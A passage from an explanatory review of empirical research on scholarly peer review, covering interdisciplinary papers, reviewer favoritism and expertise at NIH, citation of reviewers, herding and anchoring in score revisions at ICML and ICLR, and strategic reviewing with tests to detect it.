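Here pᵢ is the share of the paper (or its references) that belongs to field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields i and j, from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself, and a field's similarity to itself is 1. A paper entirely about physics scores 1 − 1 = 0. A paper that is half physics and half biology scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.4 if the two fields have a similarity of 0.2.

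A topic one standard deviation broader was associated with an acceptance rate 1.2 percentage points lower, while references one standard deviation broader were associated with a rate 0.9 points higher. These small effects suggest that journals are more likely to accept a paper that uses ideas from other fields to answer a question in one field, such as physics, than a paper whose question spans several fields.

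Broad references also reduced the penalty for a broad topic. Xiang and colleagues say the penalty disappears when both the topic and the references are broad, but their estimates imply that references one standard deviation broader than average remove a little under half of it. Removing all of it would take references more than two standard deviations broader than average.

Both kinds of breadth went with higher acceptance at journals that the publisher listed as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, but with lower acceptance at single-subject journals. This is hard to explain if interdisciplinary papers are just worse, unless authors send their better ones to the interdisciplinary journals. As in the study of 49 journals, the team had to leave out many rejected papers that it could not trace.

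The Australian and physics results may agree, since broad topics did worse in both studies. For the Australian study, Bromham and colleagues used the fields that applicants listed for their own projects, which describe a project's topic rather than its references.

### Proposals, papers and the people who decide

The most obvious difference between the grant competition and the 49 journals is that the journals' reviewers could see results. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which an unbiased reviewer can dislike a surprising proposal but welcome the resulting paper.

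Suppose a reviewer thinks that a surprising idea has a 10% chance of being right and would be worth 5 points if it were, while a safe idea has a 60% chance of being right and would be worth 1 point. The reviewer prefers the safe proposal, because its expected value is 0.60 × 1 = 0.6 points and the surprising one's is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. If both projects succeed and produce convincing papers, the reviewer now values the surprising one at 5 points and the safe one at 1. The preference reverses because of the new evidence, with no change in the reviewer's taste. The 90% of surprising ideas that turn out to be wrong may never become papers.

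The NIH renewals fit this account fairly well. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty in papers that a grant had already produced, so reviewers could often see successful new work when they considered the next proposal. They could also see a risky project's uneven results, which gave them a reason to doubt that the next few years would go better.

The studies probably also disagree partly because they measured novelty differently. The grant study counted keyword pairs that had never appeared in the medical literature, while the journal study counted unusual pairs of cited journals. An author can add a few unexpected references without changing the paper's idea, and a paper on a strange idea can cite only the usual journals. The journals' apparent preference for novelty may therefore partly be the preference for broad references that Xiang and colleagues found, especially since they and the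 journal study used papers from the same physics publisher.

Finally, the medical school ranked proposals by the reviewers' average score, while the journals' editors could overrule the reviewers. Editors choose papers for a readership and gain from publishing something people talk about. Their preference for novelty explains most of the advantage novel manuscripts had, but not why the medical reviewers penalized very novel proposals while the journals' reviewers were neutral or mildly favorable.

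## Studies that link reviewers' ties and beliefs to their scores

Reviewers of specialized work often know its authors, because few people are qualified to judge it and many of them have trained or worked together. In a 1985 survey of applicants for US National Cancer Institute grants, nearly 40% saw the institute's review system as an "old boys' network".

A reviewer may have a personal tie to an author, such as a shared employer or a paper they wrote together. The two may also belong to the same school of thought, meaning that they agree about which theories and methods are sound. Or the reviewer may benefit directly if the work succeeds, for instance because it cites the reviewer's own papers. A journal can deal with many personal ties by barring an author's colleagues from reviewing, but this rule does much less about shared schools of thought, because people who have never met can belong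 to the same one.

### Colleagues and coauthors

Wennerås and Wold (1997) found that applicants for Swedish postdoctoral fellowships in medicine got a "friendship bonus" of 0.22 points, on a scale from 0 to 4, if they worked at the same institution as a reviewer. Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, repeated the analysis with a later group of applicants and found a bonus of 15%. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, cite findings that reviewers of Korean grants slightly favored people from their present or former institutions, and that Italian promotion committees favored candidates who were colleagues or coauthors.

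Reviewers tend to come from strong institutions, so their colleagues may have better proposals. Estimates of favoritism toward colleagues are therefore reliable only to the extent that researchers adjusted well for proposal quality. A colleague may also know things that aren't in the application, such as whether the applicant usually finishes projects. That knowledge helps a funder predict what the applicant will do.

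In a 1994 study of economics journals, Laband and Piette found that articles got about four more citations on average when the editor and author shared an employer or had earned their PhDs at the same university. They suggested that editors used their connections to attract strong work.

### Schools of thought

The sociologists G. D. L. Travis and Harry Collins sat in on grant committees at Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council and saw members favor proposals from their own school of thought. In 1991 they called this cognitive particularism and argued that it matters more than the usual complaint, old-boy favoritism, which rewards people for their institution or connections. Old-boy favoritism is unfair to outsiders, but it may hardly affect the direction of science if insiders and outsiders propose much the same research. A committee dominated by one school can leave a rival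 approach without funding even if no member is helping a friend. Cognitive particularism resembles the confirmation bias that Mahoney found among behaviorists, but it concerns an applicant's whole approach instead of a single result.

Teplitskiy and his colleagues looked for something similar in the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, so their opinions about importance and originality should matter less than at other journals. The reviewers still disagreed a great deal, and their scores had a reliability of only 0.19, at the low end of the range for other journals.

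The team measured how close a reviewer was to a paper's author by counting steps through the network of coauthors. A coauthor is one step away, and a coauthor's coauthor is two. Each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). If the difference is the same for every step, a direct coauthor would score a paper about 0.22 points higher on average than someone three steps away.

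Teplitskiy and colleagues think schools of thought best explain this pattern. Scientists with similar preferences about methods tend to work together, so closeness in the coauthor network partly reflects shared views. Friendship probably doesn't explain all of the pattern, because reviewers two steps away in the network were also kinder than those further out, and neither group had much to gain from helping the author.

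However, coauthors often live in the same country, so some of the effect could be the same-country favoritism that other researchers found at physics journals. Reviewers close to the author in the network may also understand an unusual method better than outsiders. The team had no direct measure of quality, so it could not tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh.

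### Favoritism and knowledge on NIH panels

To distinguish favoritism from better knowledge, a researcher needs to know how good the work was. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) estimates this for grant applications at the NIH. A detailed draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers 93,558 R01 grant applications reviewed between 1992 and 2005.

The NIH already barred applicants' coauthors, advisers and colleagues from reviewing their applications, so Li studied intellectual closeness instead. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

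Good scientists are cited more, so applicants whom many reviewers have cited probably also write better proposals. To get around this, Li compared applicants whom the same number of panelists had cited, but who differed in how many of those panelists were permanent members rather than temporary ones. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members, who served four-year terms, had more influence. Permanent members attended every discussion and typically took on eight to ten applications per meeting, compared with one or two for temporary members.

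| What the comparison takes into account | Change in the chance of funding for each additional close permanent reviewer |
|---|---|
| Only the panel meeting | +3.3 percentage points |
| Also the applicant's background, publications and grants | +1.5 |
| Also the total number of close reviewers | +0.7 |

Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from differences between applicants. The average success rate was 21.4%, so the remaining 0.7 percentage points raised an applicant's chances by 3.1%. The corresponding figure in the published article is 2.2%.

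Li measured the quality of each proposal, including the rejected ones, by counting later citations to papers that came out of it. Applicants for these grants usually describe research that is nearly finished, and often publish it even if they don't get the money. To find the papers, she compared the wording of each proposal's title with the applicant's papers from around the time of the review. For example, the proposal "Traumatic Brain Injury and Marrow Stromal Cells" matched a paper about treating brain-injured rats with those cells. She left out papers published more than a year after the review, because the grant might have paid for them.

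Leaving out some details, she then estimated this equation:

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

If close reviewers simply favor their own field, good and bad proposals benefit equally, and c is positive. If close reviewers are better at judging quality, quality affects the decision more when they are on the panel, and d is positive.

In the draft, close permanent reviewers favored applicants but also made panels more discerning. Favoritism raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points for each additional close permanent reviewer, about as much as 75 more citations would have. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants with a close permanent reviewer, compared with 0.67 points for those without one.

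These results depend on citations being a fair measure of what panels should look for. Close reviewers might have been recognizing valuable work that others seldom cite, which would look like favoritism in Li's data. If so, citations should have predicted funding less well when close reviewers were on the panel, but they predicted it better.

Li also had to assume that applicants close to permanent members didn't write better proposals than those close to temporary ones. To avoid this assumption, she compared the same applicant's results at different meetings and got a similar estimate of favoritism, 0.7 points per close reviewer. Boudreau and colleagues had found that close reviewers were harsher, but the reviewers in their competition didn't know who the applicants were.

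### Why excluding close reviewers can make decisions worse

A panel without close reviewers avoids their favoritism but loses their knowledge. An invented example, based on a model in Li's draft, shows how the gain and the loss can offset each other. Suppose a field submits 100 proposals whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the money for any of them could instead fund other research worth 7. A close reviewer can see each proposal's exact quality, while a distant reviewer can tell only whether it is in the better half. The last column shows the total value of the funded proposals above or below that of the other research.

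| Reviewer | Proposals recommended | Number funded | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and impartial | Above 7 | 30 | 45 |
| Close, favors the field by 1 point | Above 6 | 40 | 40 |
| Close, favors the field by 2 points | Above 5 | 50 | 25 |
| Distant and impartial | Better half | 50 | 25 |
| Close, favors the field by 4 points | Above 3 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer who favors the field by one point gets ten proposals funded that fall just below the bar. The distant reviewer favors no one but makes more and larger mistakes. In the last row, the recommended proposals average only 6.5 in quality, so a panel that knows about the reviewer's bias will fund none of them.

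Li estimated what would have happened if NIH panels had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 applications would have had a different result, and the NIH would have funded 4.5% fewer of the close applicants. The research it funded would have produced 2 to 3% fewer papers and citations. This small loss gives funders a reason not to exclude close reviewers automatically, but it doesn't show that their favoritism is harmless. In the published article, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

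In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a field that looks like a club may discourage students from minorities or rural institutions from entering it. This harm would not show up in citations or in any comparison of grant applications, because those students would have produced no work in the field.

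Closeness explains only a little of the difference between good and bad panels. In the draft, a proposal one standard deviation better than another was about 6% more likely to get funding from a typical panel. In a quarter to a third of panels, better proposals were less likely to get funding, perhaps because those panels had other aims, such as supporting new investigators.

Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the coauthor network. This would keep some expert knowledge while making it harder for one school of thought to dominate. It could also bring in people who know less about the work, so Li's results are a reason to keep close reviewers and add distant ones.

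### Papers that cite the reviewer

Researchers need citations for jobs and promotions, so a reviewer benefits a little when a paper that cites them gets published. In a survey by Fong and Wilhite, more than 40% of respondents said they would add unnecessary citations before submitting to a journal known for asking for them. In another survey, 23% of 220 researchers at an American environmental health institute said that reviewers had asked them to add unnecessary citations to the reviewer's own papers. Some may have been wrong, because authors usually have to guess who reviewed their paper.

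Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, tested whether a citation actually earns a better score. They studied 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at two double-blind conferences, ICML in 2020 and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) in 2021. A simple comparison of cited and uncited reviewers would be misleading, because papers that cite experts on their topic may be better, and cited reviewers may have more expertise. The team began with this model:

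score = α₀ + α₁ × quality + α₂ × expertise + α₃ × preference + α₄ × seniority + α* × citation

Preference is how much the reviewer wanted to review the paper, and α* is the effect of being cited. The team used only papers that had at least one cited and one uncited reviewer. Both reviewers read the same paper, so subtracting one's score from the other's removes quality from the equation and avoids the noisy measure of quality that had weakened the WSDM analysis. The team measured expertise by reviewers' own ratings and, at ICML, also by how closely the paper's text resembled the reviewer's past work.

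A stricter analysis at ICML, which didn't assume a linear model, paired cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper who matched on expertise, preference and seniority.

| Analysis | Papers | Increase in score when cited | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC, linear model | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML, linear model | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
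| ICML, matched pairs | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

An increase of 0.23 points could mean that about one in four cited reviewers raises the score by a point. The team calculated that one extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so citing a reviewer would move a typical paper up by only about a quarter of that. It could still decide a borderline case.

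An uncited reviewer can have a good reason for a low score if the paper overlooks relevant work that the reviewer wrote. The team checked for this and removed three such papers from the EC data and three from the matched pairs. They couldn't check every review in the larger ICML analysis, but estimated that about 5% of the uncited reviewers had a valid complaint. If each of them took off one point, that would explain 0.05 of the 0.16-point difference.

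Earlier studies found mixed evidence. At a 2010 conference on internet measurement, for example, long papers that cited more members of the program committee were more likely to be accepted, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation was 0.13 for citations of people who had served only on the previous year's committee and so had no influence over the decision. A higher correlation for current members is what one would expect if citing them helps, but there were only 109 long papers.

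The larger study is more convincing, but nobody assigned the citations at random. Authors usually cite a reviewer because they build on the reviewer's work, so the two may share a school of thought, and the reviewer might have liked the paper just as much without the citation. Stelmakh and colleagues controlled for the reviewer's expertise and interest in the paper, but did not measure whether the reviewer agreed with its approach. If agreement explains much of the effect, authors who add citations just to flatter a reviewer will gain less than these estimates suggest.

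## Experiments on reviewers who see one another's scores

Many conferences and funding panels have reviewers score work alone, then let them read one another's reviews and revise their scores. The scores usually end up closer together. This is an improvement if reviewers changed their scores because a colleague noticed something they had missed. But reviewers may also defer to a colleague who seems to know more, or give in because they are tired of arguing. Herding means moving toward other people's verdicts without new evidence about the work, and agreement alone can't show whether it happened, either among human reviewers or among language models that see other judges' verdicts.

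*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion brought the members of each pair closer together, but different pairs agreed with each other no more than before. If discussion had helped reviewers work out the right answer, the judgments of different pairs should have moved closer together too.

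Suppose two equally reliable reviewers give a paper a 4 and a 6. Each has good reason to move to 5, since the average of two readings is more accurate than either one. If both move, the paper's average stays at 5, so an editor who averages the scores gains nothing. If only the second reviewer moves, the average falls to 4.5, and the first reviewer's original score counts for three quarters of it instead of half. A decision can therefore change because one reviewer yields more readily than the other, even though the review contains no new information about the paper.

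### The first speaker at ICML

Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at ICML in 2020 to test whether the first reviewer to comment in a paper's online discussion sways the outcome. If the other reviewers follow that first comment, an area chair could change the decision on the paper by choosing whom to ask first.

The team picked 1,544 papers that had middling scores and reviewers who disagreed, and randomly split them into two groups. In one group, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. In the other, they reversed the order. They contacted both reviewers because asking only the most positive one might have helped a paper just by adding a supporter to the discussion. Reviewers and area chairs did not know about the experiment.

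| | Most positive reviewer asked first | Most negative reviewer asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Most positive reviewer opened the discussion | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer opened the discussion | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average first score (1 to 6) | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the papers' average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Acceptance rate | 21% | 25% |

The papers with more positive openers had the lower acceptance rate, the opposite of what herding would produce, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap. The requests changed who opened the discussion for only about 44% of the papers. If they affected acceptance only through that change, a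 positive opener is unlikely to raise a paper's chances of acceptance by more than about two points compared with a negative one.

The changes in scores are more precise evidence. Positive reviewers who opened the discussion lowered their scores by 0.10 points on average, and negative reviewers who opened it raised theirs by 0.20. Both moved toward their colleagues, while the other reviewers moved the opposite way, so the papers' average scores did not change. The spread of scores within a paper shrank by about a fifth, whether a positive or a negative reviewer opened the discussion.

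The ICML experiment tested only the effect of speaking order. Reviewers could read all the reviews before anyone commented, so they could have herded toward their group's average equally in both experimental conditions. Earlier studies had found that the first proposal in a discussion strongly predicts the group's decision, but the first speaker had usually volunteered, and assertive people may both speak first and get their way. In a 1992 experiment by Weisband, randomly chosen first speakers had much less influence than volunteers, which fits the ICML result.

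### Invented scores from other reviewers

In *Social Influence among Experts*, first released in 2019, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues isolated the influence of the scores themselves. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation to solve health problems. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw an invented range of scores, attributed to other reviewers, that lay entirely above or below their own score. A control group saw only their own scores again. The awards depended on the first scores, so the deception could not affect who won.

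Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own in 47% of reviews, mostly by one point and almost always toward the invented ones. The control group changed no scores in 30 reviews. It made no difference whether the invented scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own field or another one. Deference is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers had learned only what others supposedly thought of the proposal, and the process was anonymous, so they had nobody to argue with or impress. This doesn't show that they deferred too much, since a reviewer who trusted the others as much as themselves would have changed their score nearly every time.

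Women changed their scores 12.5 percentage points more often than men (95% confidence interval about 2 to 23), after adjusting for career stage, stated confidence and other differences. The gap was larger when most of a proposal's reviewers were men, and disappeared when about 60% were women. Reviewers in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a person has written, changed their scores about 24 points less often than other reviewers.

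These differences do not seem to reflect accuracy. Men's and women's first scores were about equally far from the average of the proposal's other real reviewers, and the h-index was almost unrelated to this distance. On a panel that behaved the same way, men and star scientists would get extra weight without having judged any better, and adding women might change the panel's decisions less than expected. But distance from the average is a crude measure of accuracy, and the top tenth is a small group in a study of this size.

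### Lower scores and caution

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) used the same method in two grant competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Reviewers responded more strongly to scores lower than their own than to higher ones. Those who saw lower scores paid more attention to a proposal's weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores wrote shorter comments, often about their confidence in their own judgment or being consistent with the other reviewers.

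One of the two competitions appears to be the one that Teplitskiy and colleagues had already studied, so the papers are not independent evidence. The earlier paper also leaves some doubt about how general the asymmetry is. Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. But reviewers at the ends of the scale could only see scores on one side of their own. The comparison is therefore between reviewers with different opinions, and someone who gave a 1 may have spotted a fatal flaw. For scores from 3 to 6, where the invented scores were randomly higher or lower, reviewers changed their scores about equally often in both directions (50% and 48%).

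If low scores do influence reviewers more than high ones, sharing scores will favor safe proposals. Suppose one proposal gets an 8 and a 2, another gets two 5s, and reviewers who change a score do so by one point. At the rates at which reviewers changed extreme scores, the first proposal would lose an average of 0.64 points on its high score and gain 0.24 on its low one, so its mean score would fall by 0.20. The second proposal's score would stay the same because its reviewers already agree, so the funder would now prefer it, although both proposals started with the same mean. Sharing scores could therefore make a panel more cautious than any of its members. This would not necessarily penalize novelty, since novel proposals do not seem to divide reviewers more than others do.

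Some of this caution may be justified, since a low score can mean that a colleague has found a fatal flaw. But the scores in these experiments were invented and did not reflect any flaw, and reviewers who see only a number cannot check what it is based on.

### Holding on to a first score

About half of the medical reviewers did not change their scores after seeing those of other reviewers. They may have trusted their own judgment, or they may have been anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a starting point. Authors often suspect anchoring when a strong reply to reviewers does not raise their paper's score.

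Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, looked for anchoring in 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students. The researchers had to correct a paper without giving reviewers a reason to blame its authors for the error, so they staged a technical fault. Everyone reviewed the same invented paper about software that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. Half of the participants saw its main result in an animated graph, which showed an improvement of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For the other half, the animation was stuck on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover the fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise their reviews.

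| | Overall score (1 to 10) | Score for evidence (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck graph, first score | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Stuck graph, revised score | 5.91 | 2.39 |
| Working graph from the start | 6.04 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were close to those of reviewers who had seen the working graph all along, and the small differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61 for both). In their scores for the paper's evidence, reviewers closed the whole original gap. The overall score is a weaker test, because the fault had lowered it by only half a point. Based on the variances Liu and colleagues report, a rough 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from 0.4 points above the comparison group to 0.7 points below it. The trial therefore can't rule out considerable anchoring in overall scores.

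The participants also worked alone with an experimenter, and a reviewer who has defended a low score in front of colleagues and an area chair may find it harder to back down. Of the 54 people who saw the graph change, 39 kept the same overall score, even though the group as a whole showed no clear sign of anchoring. So if few scores change at a conference after authors reply, that alone doesn't show that its reviewers are stubborn.

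### How scores converge at ICLR

At ICLR, authors can reply to their reviews in a rebuttal, and reviewers can then revise their scores. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, compared about 73,000 scores from before and after this stage. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025, and nearly all the changes were increases. The average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9 to 10%. The strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and the average score from the paper's other reviewers. Reviewers were more likely to raise a low score, especially if the others had given the paper high scores.

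Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analyzed the same scores, excluding withdrawn papers. In 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the review process. The table shows which scores reviewers changed that year.

| First score compared with the average of the paper's other reviews | Raised | Lowered |
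|---|---|---|
| More than 2.5 points below | 51% | 0.6% |
| About 1 point below | 40% | 0.8% |
| Level | 35% | 1.1% |
| About 1 point above | 22% | 1.6% |
| At least 2.5 points above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

In the medical competition, very high scores tended to fall, while very low scores tended not to change. ICLR reviewers showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because of the rebuttals, in which authors argue only in favor of their papers. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers raised 27% of scores when authors had replied to the review and 2.7% when they had not. But authors may not bother to answer a hopeless review, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of replying.

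Learning and herding would both produce the pattern in the table. A score far below the others is more likely than most to be a mistake. A reviewer convinced by a rebuttal will raise such a score, but so will one who ignores the rebuttal and copies the other reviewers. Distinguishing the two would require some reviewers who could not see the other reviews, and Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such group. They noticed that many scores rose within an hour of the reviews' release, probably before most authors had replied. Those reviewers may have been responding to the other reviews, but they could have learned something from them.

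Nearly all of the gain in agreement came from papers that ICLR eventually accepted. It is also unclear whether the higher scores led to the acceptances or reviewers raised their scores once they saw which way the decision was going.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference whose reviewers learn nothing after the first round. They changed each simulated score at the rates seen among real reviewers, based only on the score itself and its distance from the others. The correlation between reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three fifths of the real increase, so much of the increase in agreement could arise without learning. The simulated conference also made slightly worse choices. The share of its selected papers that belonged to the best 32%, meaning those that many independent reviewers would rate highest, fell from 61.3% before the changes to 57.7% afterwards. But this result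 assumes that the changes contain no new information, and the real records don't show whether that is true.

Comparing separate committees, like comparing pairs of hospital reviewers, avoids that assumption. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, each with its own rebuttals and discussion. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before rebuttals and discussion and 0.586 after. If discussion had taught reviewers much about the papers' merits, the correlation should have risen more. However, some authors put more effort into their replies to one committee than to the other, which would have made the committees' scores agree less and could have hidden some learning.

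## Experiments on reviewers who compete with authors

Many reviewers for large conferences have also submitted papers to them. If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, these reviewers can improve their own papers' chances by giving other papers low scores. The same conflict arises when a funder or an observatory asks applicants to judge one another's proposals.

### What a low score is worth

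Suppose a workshop will accept two papers and each paper gets three scores. Ana's paper is ranked third, with an average of 6.0. She is reviewing the paper ranked second, which she thinks deserves a 7. The other two reviewers each gave it a 6, so a 7 from her would make its average 6.33. If she gives it a 4 instead, its average falls to 5.33 and her own paper gets in.

The lie works only because Ana's paper is just below the cut-off and she is reviewing one just above it. This is much less likely in a large pool. Suppose that one low score is enough to send any paper to the bottom of the ranking. A reviewer with r randomly chosen papers, at a conference that receives n papers and accepts a share p of them, can then remove r × p accepted papers on average. The next papers in line take those places, and the reviewer's own paper is among them with a probability of about:

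gain = r × p / n

The table gives exact figures for a reviewer with three papers when half of all papers are accepted. The figures are close to the formula's except in the smallest pool.

| Papers submitted | Increase in the reviewer's own chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21 percentage points |
| 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 |

Real gains should usually be smaller, because one low score out of three or four seldom gets a good paper rejected. But a large conference may in effect be many small contests. ICML had about 14 papers per area chair in 2026. If each chair accepted a fixed share of those papers, a reviewer whose own paper was in the same batch as the ones they reviewed would have nearly as much to gain as in the smallest pool.

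Most reviewers probably don't make this calculation. Nearly all the scores that reviewers changed at ICLR went up, and if the number of accepted papers is fixed, raising another paper's score slightly hurts any paper the reviewer has submitted there.

### The art exhibition game

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) tested whether people act on this incentive. Balietti describes the rules in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation). The 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. In each round they also scored three other people's images from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. High-scoring images went on display and earned money for their makers.

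In one version of the game, every displayed image earned a fixed sum. In the competitive version, the people whose images were displayed shared the reward. If four people share $12, each gets $3, but if one of them is kept out, the other three get $4 each.

Competition made the reviews less fair. A good number of reviewers deliberately gave low scores to images competing with their own, and reviewers agreed less with one another. The rejection rate rose by 20%, according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016).

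Competition also made the images more varied and innovative over time, but outside judges, who gave 23,627 ratings online, did not find them significantly more creative. The extra rejections did not raise the average quality of the images on display, because reviewers rejected more good images as well as more bad ones.

The game gave people a stronger motive to mark down rivals than most conferences do. When makers share a reward, each earns more if any rival is kept out, even if their own image is sure to get in. At a conference with fixed places, giving a rival a low score helps only a reviewer whose own paper is near the cut-off. Scientists also have to give reasons for their scores, and an editor may notice if the reasons are poor. The experiment shows that some people will mark down rivals for money when reviewing anonymously, but it can't be used to estimate how many scientists do so.

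*Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) describes a later version of the game, in which each exhibition had a fixed number of places and the prizes varied between groups. Participants played online in groups of nine. In some groups, each of the three exhibitions had two places worth 250 tokens each. In others, the top exhibition had one place worth 500, the middle one had two worth 250 each, and the bottom one had four worth 125 each. Balietti and Riedl counted a score as strategic if it was below 0.5 out of 10 and the image was competing with the reviewer's own for the same exhibition.

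Strategic scores were about equally common under both sets of prizes, but with unequal prizes they were concentrated in the top exhibition, which participants also rated the least fair. This suggests that people sabotage mainly in the contests that matter most to them. But both versions were competitive, so the comparison doesn't show how much sabotage results from competition, and some of the very low scores may have been honest. The analysis also left out every group in which someone quit, and quitting was more common with unequal prizes, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

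### Detecting dishonest rankings

A conference can't easily tell a dishonest low score from a harsh but sincere one. It could check whether reviewers with competing papers give lower scores overall, but those reviewers could avoid detection by raising the scores of weak papers while lowering those of strong ones. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) develops a test for contests in which reviewers rank papers instead of scoring them, where manipulation can't show up as a general drop in scores.

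When reviewers score papers, a selfish reviewer does best by giving every paper the lowest mark. When they rank papers, they have to put one first, and the dishonest ranking that helps a selfish reviewer most depends on the quality of the reviewer's own paper, which shouldn't affect an honest ranking.

For each reviewer, the test calculates the difference between where their own paper finished and where it would have finished on average if they had ranked the others at random. It adds up these differences, then repeatedly shuffles the record of who wrote which paper and recalculates the total each time. If the real total favors the reviewers more than about 95% of the shuffled totals do, some reviewers probably ranked other papers in a way that helped their own.

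Stelmakh and colleagues proved that this test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time if organizers assign papers at random and reviewers' honest opinions are unrelated to what they themselves have written. The second condition is doubtful in research because reviewers may sincerely prefer work that resembles their own, but the test can tolerate some violations of this condition.

To find out how people cheat, the team asked 55 students in a graduate course to play a game in which they were supposed to manipulate rankings. Each student played one of 20 players, each with a different number from 1 to 20 representing the quality of their work. A player saw four other players' numbers, ranked those players, and tried to finish as high as possible in the combined ranking.

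Suppose a player with a 10 sees a 16, a 12, a 7 and a 2. The honest ranking is 16, 12, 7, 2. In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the team could classify reversed the honest order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, 96% had found a better strategy: putting the closest rivals last, which here gives 2, 16, 7, 12. The player is unlikely to overtake the 16 or fall behind the 2, so ranking those two highly carries little risk.

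The team then ran the test on 1,000 random selections of 20 students. The students had played the first four rounds against computer programs that ranked honestly and the fifth against one another.

| Share of trials in which the test detected cheating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an honest ranking for comparison | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
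| Without one | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test is designed to detect lies that benefit the player who tells them. Without an honest ranking for comparison, it can only compare each lie with other players' rankings, which were also lies. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the poor result in the fifth round to an unlucky assignment of players that gave them little chance to cheat successfully.

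To use the test reliably, a conference would therefore need impartial people to rank the papers again, but conferences ask authors to review mainly because such people are scarce. The test also detects cheating in a group as a whole, so it can't identify which reviewers cheated.

### How little is known about real reviewers

Researchers have almost no direct evidence of how often real reviewers mark down their competitors. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) quotes a 2008 complaint by Langford that some badly argued rejections come from reviewers who want to keep a competitor out. But an author can't tell from a bad review whether the reviewer was dishonest or just careless.

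Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) note in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* that the US National Science Foundation briefly tried a method of reviewing proposals that was meant to discourage such behavior. Xu and colleagues describe that method, and another for allocating telescope time, as open to manipulation. Their conclusion is about the rules and is not evidence that any applicant exploited them.

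Dhull and colleagues also cite a simulation by Thurner and Hanel in which even a small share of selfish reviewers considerably lowered the quality of accepted papers. A simulation can't show how many real reviewers are selfish. In the medical school's grant competition, Boudreau and colleagues found no clear sign that rivalry made reviewers harsher on proposals close to their own work.

Conferences probably have better evidence in their own files. They could compare the scores that reviewers with and without competing submissions gave the same paper. They would have to account for other differences between the two groups, since those who review because they submitted a paper may be younger or know the topic better.

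### Splitting reviewers into groups

Organizers can remove the incentive without knowing how common cheating is. In the partition method, they split the authors into two groups, and each group reviews only the other's papers. They then rank each group's papers separately and give each group its own share of the places.

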